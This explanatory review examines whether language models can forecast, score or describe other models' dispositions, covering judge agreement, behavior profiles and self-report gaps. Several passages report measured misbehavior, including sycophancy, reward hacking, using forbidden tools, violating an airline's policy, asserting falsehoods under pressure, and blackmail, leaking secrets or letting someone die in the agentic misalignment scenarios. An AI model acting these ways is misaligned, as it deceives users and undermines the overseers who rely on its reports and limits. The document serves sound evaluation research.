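# Can Language Models Accurately Characterize the Dispositions of Other Models?

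## What it means for one model to characterize another

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a large body of writing to predict what comes next, then trains it further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and, increasingly, operate software as an agent. Developers release these models in series, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Alibaba's Qwen. A model family is the set of models from one developer or one series. Its members often share training data and methods, and therefore some habits.

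Developers and researchers now routinely use one language model to describe another. A model may score another model's conversations for honesty, or forecast how often a newly released model will refuse a request. The model being described is the target, and a model that scores or compares the target's outputs is a judge. Peer assessment is a broader term for any forecast, score, ranking or description of one model by another. A self-report is a model's own statement of how it behaves or would behave.

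### Dispositions as rates

A peer assessment has to describe a model's disposition correctly. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way under certain conditions, measured as a rate over many trials. Many trials are needed because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw different answers. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) studied the advice that models give on social dilemmas. It sampled 20 answers from each model to each dilemma and measured the share that recommended, for example, the empathetic course over the detached one. A rate measured from 20 answers is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the model's true rate is 50%.

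A disposition also differs from a capability. More capability never makes a model worse at a task, but Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that a model can fail by having too much or too little of a tendency such as risk aversion.

A simple example of a disposition is how often a model drops a correct answer to a factual question when the user pushes back without giving a reason. Researchers treat this behavior as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user at the expense of the truth. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured it separately for each subject in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many academic fields. Each subject is one condition, and the disposition in that condition is the share of correct answers that the model gives up.

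The conditions have to be part of the definition, because small changes in them can change the rate a lot. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) put the same objection to small open models and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. OLMo-2 7B never gave up a correct answer when it had to name a letter immediately, but it gave up 19.7% of them when it could write 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). Each figure is correct for its own conditions. Longer replies also let models correct wrong answers. After the objection, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its errors when it had 96 tokens and 43.2% when it had 1,024. A rate that counts every change of answer combines these corrections with cases where the model gave in.

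The wording of the objection matters as much. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), Huang and Zhang replayed fixed conversations with eleven frontier models about 760,000 times, with and without a line of pushback, and measured how much more often the models changed their verdicts when the line was included. On short moral vignettes, GPT-5 mini's rate of changing its verdict rose 38.1 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 4.7 points when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose 13.1 points under the confident opinion and 21.7 under the mild dispute, so which of the two models is more sycophantic depends on how the user disagrees. It also depends on the mix of questions. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose 25.5 points on average under the confident opinion, but 91.7 points on the ten vignettes where its repeated answers had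 been most divided.

Researchers can check an assessor's claim that a model is sycophantic only if the claim specifies a situation in which the model behaves that way. Preferably, the claim also includes a number that measures the behavior.

### Why people turn to models for this

One reason is the volume of answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues had 25 models answer each of 2,262 dilemmas 20 times in free prose, producing more than 1.1 million answers. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched each answer to one of two courses of action written in advance. The researchers checked 100 of its decisions by hand and agreed with all of them. This is a relatively easy task for a judge because it doesn't involve rating the answers.

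Agents produce even more material to read. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, collected 345,667 trajectories (step-by-step records of agents at work). They had a model label each of the 947,383 steps in a sample of 27,803 trajectories by the kind of action it contained. A person spending a minute on each step would need nearly eight working years to do this.

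The other reason is that many situations are hard to test directly. Blandfort and Pawar note that behavioral tests cover a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may meet, and that long tasks involving tools and several parties take a lot of work to build and are hard to measure faithfully. A forecast from another model would take little work. But researchers can check the accuracy of such forecasts only where they have measurements, and must then hope that it carries over to settings where they have none.

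### What the assessor gets and what it returns

An assessor may be given only the target's name, so that it has to rely on what its training data contained about that model, which may be nothing if the model is recent. It may also be given a description of the situation, such as "a user disputes a correct answer in a law exam", or transcripts of the target's behavior. A record of measured behavior provides rates from other conditions, such as how often the target gave way in history and in physics, from which the assessor can extrapolate to law. The assessor gets the most help when it sees the exact test questions.

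Blandfort and Pawar compared several of these levels of information. For some forecasts, they used a fixed outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, which had the target's name and measured history. The level of information affects what we can conclude from a good forecast. An assessor that sees the exact questions may forecast well just by noticing that some are hard and that models in general waver on hard questions.

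The answer can take several forms too, and each calls for its own check.

| What the assessor returns | Example | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The target will give up 30% of its correct law answers | The measured rate |
| Score | This transcript rates 4 out of 5 for sycophancy | Human readers' scores, or the measured rate |
| Ranking | Model A gives way more often than model B | The order of the measured rates |
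| Guess at identity | Model A wrote this reply | The true author |
| Written profile | Defers to confident users but holds firm on arithmetic | Measured rates in the situations the profile mentions |

Zhao and colleagues apply terms from personality psychology to agents. A questionnaire that a model fills out about itself is a self-report, a judge's rating of another model is an informant report, and a count of what the model did is behavioral data. For models, informant reports and behavioral data often overlap because a judge often does the counting.

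### Three demands on accuracy

Suppose an assessor forecasts that a target will give up 10, 20, 30 and 40% of its correct answers in four subjects, and the measured rates are 40, 50, 60 and 70%. The forecast ranks the subjects correctly but is 30 percentage points too low for each one.

It gets the order of the situations exactly right. The usual measure here is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For these forecasts it is 1, the best possible value. (With real data, random error in the measured rates puts a limit on it, the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could reach.)

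The forecasts badly understate how often the behavior occurs. Their mean absolute error, the average size of the misses regardless of direction, is 30 percentage points. Their signed bias, the average of predicted rate minus measured rate, is −30 points, where a negative value means the forecasts are too low.

Forecasts can match the order of the measured rates without matching their level, and vice versa. If the measured rates had been 70, 60, 50 and 40%, the same forecasts would have had the same mean absolute error and the same signed bias, but a correlation of −1. An assessor that answered 55% for every subject would have a signed bias of zero and an average miss of only 10 points on either set of rates, but its answers would not show in which subjects the model gives way most. Llama-3.3-70B gave a constant forecast when Blandfort and Pawar asked how often it would give way in each subject.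 It answered 0% throughout, which scores zero for correlation under their rules. An evaluator needs the order to decide which situations to test first, and the level to decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

A characterization should also be specific to its target, which neither measure tests. The forecasts of 10, 20, 30 and 40% might fit any other model equally well. If the fourth subject is simply harder than the first, most models will waver more on it, and an assessor that relies only on this difference will achieve a high correlation for every target. Its forecasts would then describe assistants in general rather than anything particular to this one.

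Psychologists ran into the same problem with people judging people. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, took the standard test of the time, in which a judge fills out a questionnaire the way he thinks another person did, and split the judge's error on each item into four parts:

- the judge's overall level, compared with the level at which people answer on average;
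- how far this particular person's answers run above or below that average;
- how people in general answer this item, where skill amounts to what Cronbach called stereotype accuracy;
- whatever remains, which concerns this person on this item, and where skill is differential accuracy.

A judge can know a group's norms very well and still be unable to tell its members apart, and the total score will not show this inability.

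Cronbach also showed that trying to individualize judgments on weak evidence can make them less accurate. Squared error is smallest when the standard deviation of a judge's estimates equals that of the true values multiplied by the correlation between the two. If IQ scores have a standard deviation of 16 and a judge's estimates correlate 0.4 with them, the estimates should have a standard deviation of 6.4. A judge who spreads them over the full 16 does worse than one who gives everybody the average, even though he ranks people better than chance.

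Later work on first impressions makes the same distinction under other names. In *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022) separate normative accuracy from distinctive accuracy. A perceiver can reach normative accuracy by knowing what people are usually like, but distinctive accuracy requires seeing how a particular person differs from the usual. People generally show more normative than distinctive accuracy.

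The corresponding test for language models is whether a forecast that ignores the target predicts its behavior just as well. A researcher can get such a forecast by asking what capable AI agents in general would do (a generic-agent question), or by averaging the measured behavior of other models (the cross-model mean). How much a model-specific forecast could add varies enormously with the behavior being measured. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the individual model accounts for about 4% of the reliable variation in how well models do across exam subjects, and for about 97% in tests of whether agents keep to a company's policies. A generic forecast can therefore capture nearly all of the reliable variation in the exam results, but almost none of it in the policy tests.

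### Chance and agreement between raters

When the assessor returns a label or a guess, researchers compare its accuracy with the chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing. If the assessor has to name the author of a text from ten equally likely candidates, the chance level is 10%, so 30% accuracy is informative. With only two equally likely candidates, 50% accuracy is no better than chance.

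The same correction applies when a judge's labels are compared with a human's. Cohen's kappa takes the observed share of agreement between two raters, P_o, and the share P_e that they would reach by chance given how often each uses each label:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction for chance can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports raw agreement 34 to 41 points above kappa for all 21 judges it covers on *MT-Bench*, a set of chatbot questions on which raters pick the better of two answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 84.9% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.511, which implies that about 69% agreement would be expected by chance.

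A weakness of kappa for safety work is that it can be near zero despite high raw agreement when the behavior of interest is rare, as it often is. Suppose two raters each flag 5 of 100 transcripts and never flag the same one. They agree on 90 of the 100, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. If three of their flags had coincided, raw agreement would have risen only to 96%, but kappa would have risen to 0.58. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their bounds, Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 on file-reading violations but slightly negative on two other measures. The paper attributes most such negative scores to the rarity of the violations.

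Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. Rare labels distort it in the same way as kappa, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percentage agreement alongside both coefficients. Neither coefficient shows which models benefit from a judge's errors. A judge may favor its own outputs (self-preference) or those of related models (family preference) and still have a respectable kappa.

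Human labels are an uncertain standard. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that human raters comparing the same pair of answers on *MT-Bench* agreed 82.7% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.478.

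## Measured behavior profiles as the standard of comparison

A description of a model's disposition can be accurate only if that disposition is stable. If the model's behavior shifts from one batch of tasks to the next, a description that fits the first batch will not fit the second, however skilled the assessor. Researchers check for stability by measuring a behavior profile, a set of rates or scores that describe how a model tends to act, and then measuring it again with different material.

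### Profiles from agents at work

Zhao and colleagues looked for such profiles in their archive of agent trajectories from tasks such as software engineering, web browsing and research. Their method, A-B-D (Agent Behavioral-Data), computes 318 candidate features for each trajectory. Of these, 211 describe the actions a labeling model identified in it, for example how often a planning step follows an evaluation. The other 107 come from a dictionary-based program that measures the language, mostly by calculating the share of words in categories such as pronouns and negations.

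An agent's behavior also depends on its harness, the software that passes the model its task and carries out its commands. The researchers therefore estimated how much each kind of task and each harness shifts a feature on average, and subtracted these shifts. They then kept only the features that passed three tests:

- Random halves of the trajectories had to give similar averages for the same model on the same kind of task, with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7.
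- Models that scored high on one kind of task had to score high on others, with an average correlation of at least 0.3.
- Differences between models had to account for at least 10% of the variance that remained.

Only 79 features passed the 10% threshold, which is low. Even for the action feature that best distinguished models, 64% of the remaining variance was between runs of the same model. A single transcript is therefore weak evidence about a model's profile.

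Factor analysis, which uses a few underlying dimensions to explain why many features rise and fall together, reduced the 79 features to six factors.

| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Planful | States what it will do next at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just observed before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o |
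| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with interjections such as "Great" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp |
| Absolutist | Uses many words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro |

The trait names are broader than what was measured. For example, a model counts as "responsible" in this scheme if it words its messages politely, even though it may delete the wrong files.

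The researchers repeated the whole analysis twelve times, leaving out a different kind of task each time, to see whether the factors depended on any one kind. The two action factors, planful and deliberate, were almost unchanged in every run. The absolutist factor changed a lot without the software tasks and disappeared without the dialogue tasks.

It is less certain whether the action factors measure what their names suggest. A person labeled 56 of the same steps, and the labeling model's agreement with that person was low, with a kappa of 0.30 overall, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. The model found planning in 22 steps, and the person found it in 11. The planful factor therefore reproducibly measures what one model labels as planning, but a human reader might disagree with those labels. The four language factors avoid this problem because they need no labeling model.

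Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) relied more on human reading in *AGENTHABIT*. Three of them each spent over 20 hours comparing how eight models handled the same everyday tasks, and three language models read the same 408 trajectories. Their notes produced 716 candidate differences, which they merged into 23 axes. One axis records whether an agent asks the user questions only before its first answer, only afterwards, at both points, or never. A judge that doesn't know which model produced a trajectory picks a label on each axis, and a model's profile is each label's share over many tasks.

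Song and colleagues profiled 18 models in this way on 86 new tasks, with three runs of each. The judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators in 83.5% of the cases where there was one. (The kappa of 0.83 that they report implies chance agreement of only about 4%, which seems far too low for a choice among a few labels.)

Their stability test is the most informative one described here. They built a profile of each model from a random tenth of the tasks and found its closest match among all the profiles built from the other tasks. The match was the same model 80.2% of the time, against about 6% by chance, and 89.9% of the time when they used half of the tasks. Habits common to all assistants could not produce this result. With a tenth of the tasks, 98.9% of the profiles matched a model from the right family, so most of the wrong matches were with other models in the same family.

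Some attempts to change the profiles had little effect. Training Gemma 4 12B on Claude Opus 5's trajectories left the similarity of the two profiles at about 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Direct instructions changed some behaviors much more than others. Telling the same Gemma model to make heavy use of decorative symbols raised the rate of that behavior from 3.2% to 96.5%, but for an average axis the requested behavior rose only from 3.3% to 21.5%. A profile therefore describes a model's behavior under a particular set of instructions.

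### Profiles from written scenarios

Ordinary tasks rarely give a model a chance to act on impulse or yield to social pressure, so some researchers write situations that do. Taubenfeld and colleagues, for example, use social dilemmas of the kind psychologists call situational judgment tests.

The team started from 260 statements in published questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They reworded each as a tendency in giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in the shoes of a person one is angry with became a tendency to recommend doing so. They dropped statements that had no equivalent in advice, such as sweating when anxious, and generated 16 dilemmas from each of the remaining 155. Three people checked every dilemma and unanimously approved 2,262 of the 2,480.

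Even when ten human participants split about evenly on a dilemma, a model repeated its preferred recommendation in more than 90% of its answers to the same dilemma on average. Models from different developers also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. Advice on these dilemmas is therefore a stable disposition, but much of it is common to assistants in general.

*Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tests whether a profile carries over from one kind of task to another. Its 3,200 scenarios cover 20 behavioral patterns, such as financial risk-taking, obedience and modesty. Each scenario offers two sensible options that differ on one pattern. The scenarios come in four kinds: the model says what it would do itself, advises a user on everyday life, advises on how to handle a task, or carries out the task.

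Within one kind of scenario, profiles built from separate halves of the material correlated at 0.933 on average. Across different kinds of scenario, the average correlation fell to 0.76. The two kinds of advice agreed best, at 0.89, while first-person choices and task profiles correlated at only about 0.63. Random error explains very little of this drop, because at the reliability the split halves imply, it would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.96.

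The split-half figure shows that the measurement is repeatable, but the models might all have nearly the same profile. Only a test like the matching in AgentHabit can show that a profile is specific to one model. The study also covered only nine open-weight models, most of them small.

For peer assessment, the fall to 0.63 matters most. An assessor that has read only conversations in which a model says what it would do may describe those conversations perfectly and still misjudge how the model actually behaves.

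### The case that profiles are artifacts

A more radical objection is that the stability itself comes from the test format. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 questionnaires and behavioral tasks and compared the results with large human samples. Their argument depends on reverse-keyed items. A neuroticism scale might contain "I worry about things" and, reversed, "I keep my cool". A neurotic respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent that favors high numbers agrees with both.

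They write a response x as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the respondent's trait, b its response bias and ε random noise. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. On average, a respondent's answers to ordinary items come to θ + b, and its answers to reversed items to 2m − θ + b. Half the difference between the two averages gives the distance of the trait from the midpoint, and half their sum, minus m, gives the bias. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to everything has a trait of 3, which is exactly neutral, and a bias of +1.

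The same model of responding yields a test for a whole group of people or models. Across respondents, the covariance between the average on ordinary items and the average on reversed items equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation ρ between the two averages is therefore positive if respondents differ mainly in bias, and negative if they differ mainly in the trait, since those with high averages on ordinary items then tend to have low averages on reversed items. The share of the variation that comes from bias is (1 + ρ)/2.

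For the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), ρ ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in 20,993 people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in the models. Bias thus accounted for 9–16% of the variation among people and 81–90% of the variation among models. Bias also inflated the usual indicators of a good test. Across the 29 instruments, the consistency of the models' answers fell almost linearly as the share of reversed items rose (r = −0.95), and it was near zero on balanced instruments.

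This is strong evidence against reading most questionnaire scores as traits, though the problem is smaller for the most capable models. The average absolute bias was 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for the ten proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

Response bias can affect behavioral tasks too. In a series of lottery choices, a model may favor whichever option is labeled B, and if B is usually the risky option, the model will appear risk-seeking. Meyer and colleagues suggest using balanced instruments and measures designed for language models. The latter infer a disposition from behavior over many varied prompts and model the response bias explicitly.

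The objection barely applies to A-B-D and AgentHabit, because an agent at work has no rating scale or lettered option to favor. The dilemmas of Taubenfeld and colleagues are also fairly safe from it because models answer in free prose, although the order in which a dilemma presents the two actions could still affect the answers. The forced choices of Liu and colleagues most resemble the tasks that failed, so the resulting profiles can be trusted only if each pole of a pattern appears equally often in each position.

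### What models say about themselves

Asking a model about itself takes very little compute compared with collecting thousands of trajectories. In the AgentHabit study, 14 of the models answered a multiple-choice question about their typical behavior on each of the 23 axes, ten times per question, with the options shuffled. The answer a model gave most often matched its most common behavior on 50.9% of the axes, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Terra did best at 69.6%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was barely above chance at 34.8%.

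Random guessing is a lenient baseline because the profiled models have an average pairwise similarity of 0.80. A model that only reported what assistants usually do would probably also beat 33.3%, so the 50.9% result is weak evidence that models know anything specific to themselves.

Personality questionnaires are a worse guide to how models behave. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models two questionnaires and a set of tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Instructing models to adopt an agreeable persona made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy. Zhao and colleagues found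 an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 between their six factors and self-reported Big Five scores.

One explanation is that models can recognize what a questionnaire is meant to measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire answers with the probabilities the models assigned to prewritten replies to real user queries. Human raters had already linked each reply to particular values or traits. Two questionnaires on the same subject produced similar rankings of a model's values or traits, with average correlations of 0.74 and 0.77, but their correlations with the reply-based rankings were between 0.11 and 0.31. When the researchers reworded the items to make their purpose less obvious, the models' answers became less consistent.

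The errors run in different directions, so an evaluator can't correct for them with a single adjustment. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often claim to think before acting and then recommend impulsive actions. Liu and colleagues found nearly the reverse in nine models, which described themselves as more prone to emotional impulses than they were in the scenarios. This discrepancy of 47.5 percentage points was the largest they found, compared with an average of 22.7 across all patterns.

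All these questionnaires came from human psychology, so the problem might be that they ask chatbots about things like parties and moods. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, avoided this problem by writing 300 items about things language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models 30 times, and the answers formed five highly consistent factors. He then had 151 people rate samples of the models' replies to ordinary prompts on the same five factors.

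The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings did contain a usable signal, since they correlated 0.51 on average with observer models' ratings. Self-report came closest to matching human ratings on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but even that confidence interval included zero. For guardedness, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded.

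A coherent self-description is therefore no evidence of an accurate one. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite adjectives and compared the results with ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. The proprietary models consistently described themselves as heroic and kindly figures, with the android Data from *Star Trek* among the nearest matches. The paper contrasts the precision, kindness and obedience in these self-ratings with hallucination, sycophancy and agents that ignore instructions. This contrast is qualitative and is weaker evidence than the correlations above, but it is consistent with them.

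### When self-reports do predict behavior

A serious rival explanation for the negative results is that the trait measures were too broad or the test was too hard, rather than anything about the models. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that broad personality traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Earlier studies also put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations.

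They therefore compared a Big Five questionnaire with one based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which asks about a specific action in a specific context, such as whether the respondent intends to turn over cards carefully in this card game. In people, such intentions correlate at about 0.47 with later behavior. The researchers tested eleven models on four tasks. They ran each model under 54 settings that varied the randomness of its output, its standing instructions, and which of two opposing policies the questionnaire described, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. They then checked whether a model's behavior changed along with its answers across settings.

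When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, models' answers correlated with their behavior at 0.25 on average, or 0.40 without the test of implicit bias, which is within the range found in people. The correlations for the Big Five traits were at most 0.07 on the other three tasks. Moving the task to a fresh conversation had a different effect on each behavior.

| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one arrangement and the other |
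|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (calibrated confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The last column explains much of the pattern. It shows the correlation between a model's behavior after the questionnaire and its behavior under the same settings in a fresh conversation. For sycophancy, the two were unrelated, although the self-reports stayed fairly consistent, at 0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire acted as a mild instruction, because a model that has just evaluated a policy tends to adopt it. The apparent self-knowledge about sycophancy came from text still in the model's context.

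For honesty, by contrast, most of the relation remained after the separation. It also remained for implicit bias, but it was reversed. A model gave its most stereotyped answers under the settings in which it declared the strongest intention to judge without bias. A forecaster who knew this could still use the self-report by reversing it, but the researchers' figure of 0.40 excludes this task.

The correlation between self-reports and behavior also varied widely by model. When the two were measured in separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation, at 0.65 and 0.66, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports steadier but did not restore the link to behavior in any of them.

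These results are compatible with Contreras's because the two studies measure different things. He asked whether models that call themselves more guarded than others actually are more guarded, which is what a buyer or regulator comparing models needs to know. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether one model's behavior varies with its own statements. Self-reports can track that variation and still be useless for ranking models. Their work does show that a question about a specific action can be informative where a question about character is not, provided the behavior doesn't depend on what the conversation already contains.

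### A fair standard for a peer's description

Researchers also have to check one model's description of another against behavior under the conditions the description refers to, including the kind of task, the harness, the standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation. If they show the describing model the other model's first-person choices but score the description against task execution, even a perfect reading of those choices may correlate at only about 0.63 with the behavior measured during the tasks.

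The model version has to match as well. Zhao and colleagues profiled the June and October 2024 releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the planful factor, the June release scored about one standard deviation above the average model and the October release about one below. The same data include two entries for Claude Opus 4.5, one with a release date and one without, which are probably the same model. These entries differ by at most 0.7 standard deviations on five of the factors, which gives a rough idea of the error, but by 3 on the unstable absolutist factor. The gap of about two standard deviations in planfulness between the Sonnet releases is well outside that error. A peer that learned about the June release from its training data could therefore describe that release correctly and be wrong about the October one.

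Finally, the measurement needs enough repetition to show how reliable it is. Reliability is the correlation expected between two independent measurements of the same size, and its square root is the noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect forecaster could expect to reach. In the study by Contreras, the reliability of the human ratings ranged from 0.31 to 0.62, which puts the ceiling between 0.55 and 0.78. A correlation of 0.5 would be a good result for a peer forecasting such ratings, but a poor one for a peer forecasting the profiles of Liu and colleagues, where the ceiling within one kind of scenario is about 0.98.

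## Forecasting a model's behavior from general knowledge and from its record

The most thorough test of such forecasts comes from a study of self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar wanted to know whether a model's statements about its own behavior contain anything an outsider could not have said, so they had outsiders forecast that behavior too. They measured twelve models on nine behavioral tests and compared the measured rates with forecasts from fifteen methods.

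Six of the twelve entries are small or mid-size models, such as Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 nano. The other six are three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each included once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The pool therefore has only nine distinct models, from six developers.

| Test | Behavior whose rate counts | Conditions scored |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answers an exam question correctly | 23 subjects |
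| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 23 subjects |
| Reward hacking | Picks an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points | 23 subjects |
| DiscrimEval | Decides for an applicant more or less often than for a 40-year-old white man | 33 pairs of topic and group |
| PropensityBench | Uses a forbidden tool under mounting pressure | 10 task scenarios |
| MASK | Asserts something it does not believe, under pressure | 9 pairs of domain and prompt style |
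| τ² policy | As an airline's agent, makes a change that the airline forbids | 7 tasks |
| τ² transfer | Hands the same insistent customer over to a human | 7 tasks |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmails, leaks secrets or lets someone die when its goal is under threat | 24 scenarios |

Blandfort and Pawar used some of each test's conditions to choose the wording and settings of every forecasting method. They then fixed these choices and scored the methods once on the remaining conditions. Agentic misalignment had no tuning conditions, so they ran the methods on it with settings from the other tests. Before the final scoring, they wrote down thirteen expected outcomes, of which nine came true as written, one partly and three not at all.

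### Controls for noise and for shared behavior

To set the noise ceiling for each model and test, Blandfort and Pawar used each measured rate and its number of trials to simulate the whole measurement twice, then correlated the two sets of simulated rates. They averaged the correlations over 300 such pairs to estimate reliability. They dropped a model from a test if its reliability there was below 0.5 or if it never showed the behavior, since rates that are all zero can't be ranked. This left 93 of the 108 combinations of model and test.

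The two controls for behavior that models share were the cross-model mean, which excluded any variant of the target model, and the generic-agent question, which included the same information as the question about a particular model.

Even a forecast that passes these controls may not reflect knowledge of the target. When models were given the exact test questions, their self-forecasts added a little predictive power to the cross-model mean (partial correlation +0.12). But a model would produce the same result if it interpreted the questions well in a way the other models happened not to.

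Llama-3.3-70B's sycophancy forecasts illustrate the scoring. From a description alone, it forecast 0% for itself in every subject, and in Blandfort and Pawar's example subject it also forecast 0% for a capable AI assistant in general. They then showed it the actual questions and objections, and it estimated how likely it was to give way on each one. Its forecast for a subject was the average of these estimates over the subject's 20 questions, and these forecasts correlated at +0.20 with the measured rates. The cross-model mean, which requires no input from Llama, correlated at +0.37.

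### More information helps, whoever receives it

| Forecast | Information | Mean correlation | Median share of noise ceiling | Signed bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Description | +0.04 | 0.00 | −19 |
| Generic-agent question | Description | +0.16 | 0.16 | −7 |
| Self-forecast | Target's record | +0.19 | 0.23 | – |
| Outside analyst | Target's record | +0.28 | 0.34 | – |
| Self-forecast | Exact questions | +0.24 | 0.27 | −9 |
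| Generic-agent question | Exact questions | +0.28 | 0.36 | −2 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, averaged | Exact questions | +0.35 | 0.47 | −8 |
| Cross-model mean | Other models' measured rates | +0.53 | 0.69 | −1 |

At every level of information, outsiders did at least as well as the model itself. With the target's record, the outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, beat the targets by 0.10 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.19). MASK alone accounts for more than half of that gap in a simple average over the eight tests in this comparison, because the analyst scored +0.66 on it and the targets scored +0.21. When the analyst received the record as one block of text instead of a series of questions and answers, its average rose slightly, to +0.30.

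Blandfort and Pawar had each of the six small models read all six models' records, to rule out the possibility that Claude Sonnet 4 reads records better than the small models do. The forecasts correlated at +0.24 when a model read its own record and at +0.25 when it read another's. The useful information is therefore in the record, and a model has no special ability to interpret its own.

When Blandfort and Pawar matched the models one by one, a model's answers correlated at +0.27 with its own behavior and at +0.25 with another model's, so a single peer is no better than the target. The group's higher correlation of +0.35, based on other models' answers about themselves, probably comes from averaging, which cancels out some of the individual errors. It is not evidence that peers understand the target better than it understands itself.

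Two other studies also found that models have little advantage in predicting themselves. In *Looking Inward* (2024), most untrained models' predictions about themselves matched their own answers no better than they matched another model's. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) reports at most a marginal advantage when models predict what their own forecasts will depend on.

The most resource-intensive method used simulation instead of asking for a forecast. An auxiliary model wrote new scenarios from the description, the target acted them out, and a grader counted how often the behavior occurred. This method scored only +0.14 on average, but +0.56 on agentic misalignment, the best result of any method on that test. Oddly, showing the auxiliary model the original prompts lowered that score to +0.27. Blandfort and Pawar found that the model then imitated the prompts' email-inbox format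 but rarely recreated the pressure that made models misbehave.

### Where a general theory of assistants is enough

Blandfort and Pawar estimate the model-specific share of behavior as

share = 1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the target's rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the noise ceiling. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the other models account for 44% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 56% is specific to the target.

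| Test | Model-specific share | Generic-agent question, exact questions | Analyst with record | Cross-model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.04 | +0.40 | +0.19 | +0.83 |
| Reward hacking | 0.10 | +0.38 | +0.48 | +0.89 |
| Sycophancy | between 0.10 and 0.62 | +0.43 | +0.37 | +0.67 |
| MASK | between 0.10 and 0.62 | +0.37 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| PropensityBench | 0.62 | +0.43 | +0.35 | +0.46 |
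| τ² transfer | 0.69 | +0.02 | +0.22 | +0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | 0.76 | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.31 |
| τ² policy | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.09 |
| Agentic misalignment | – | +0.27 | – | +0.30 |

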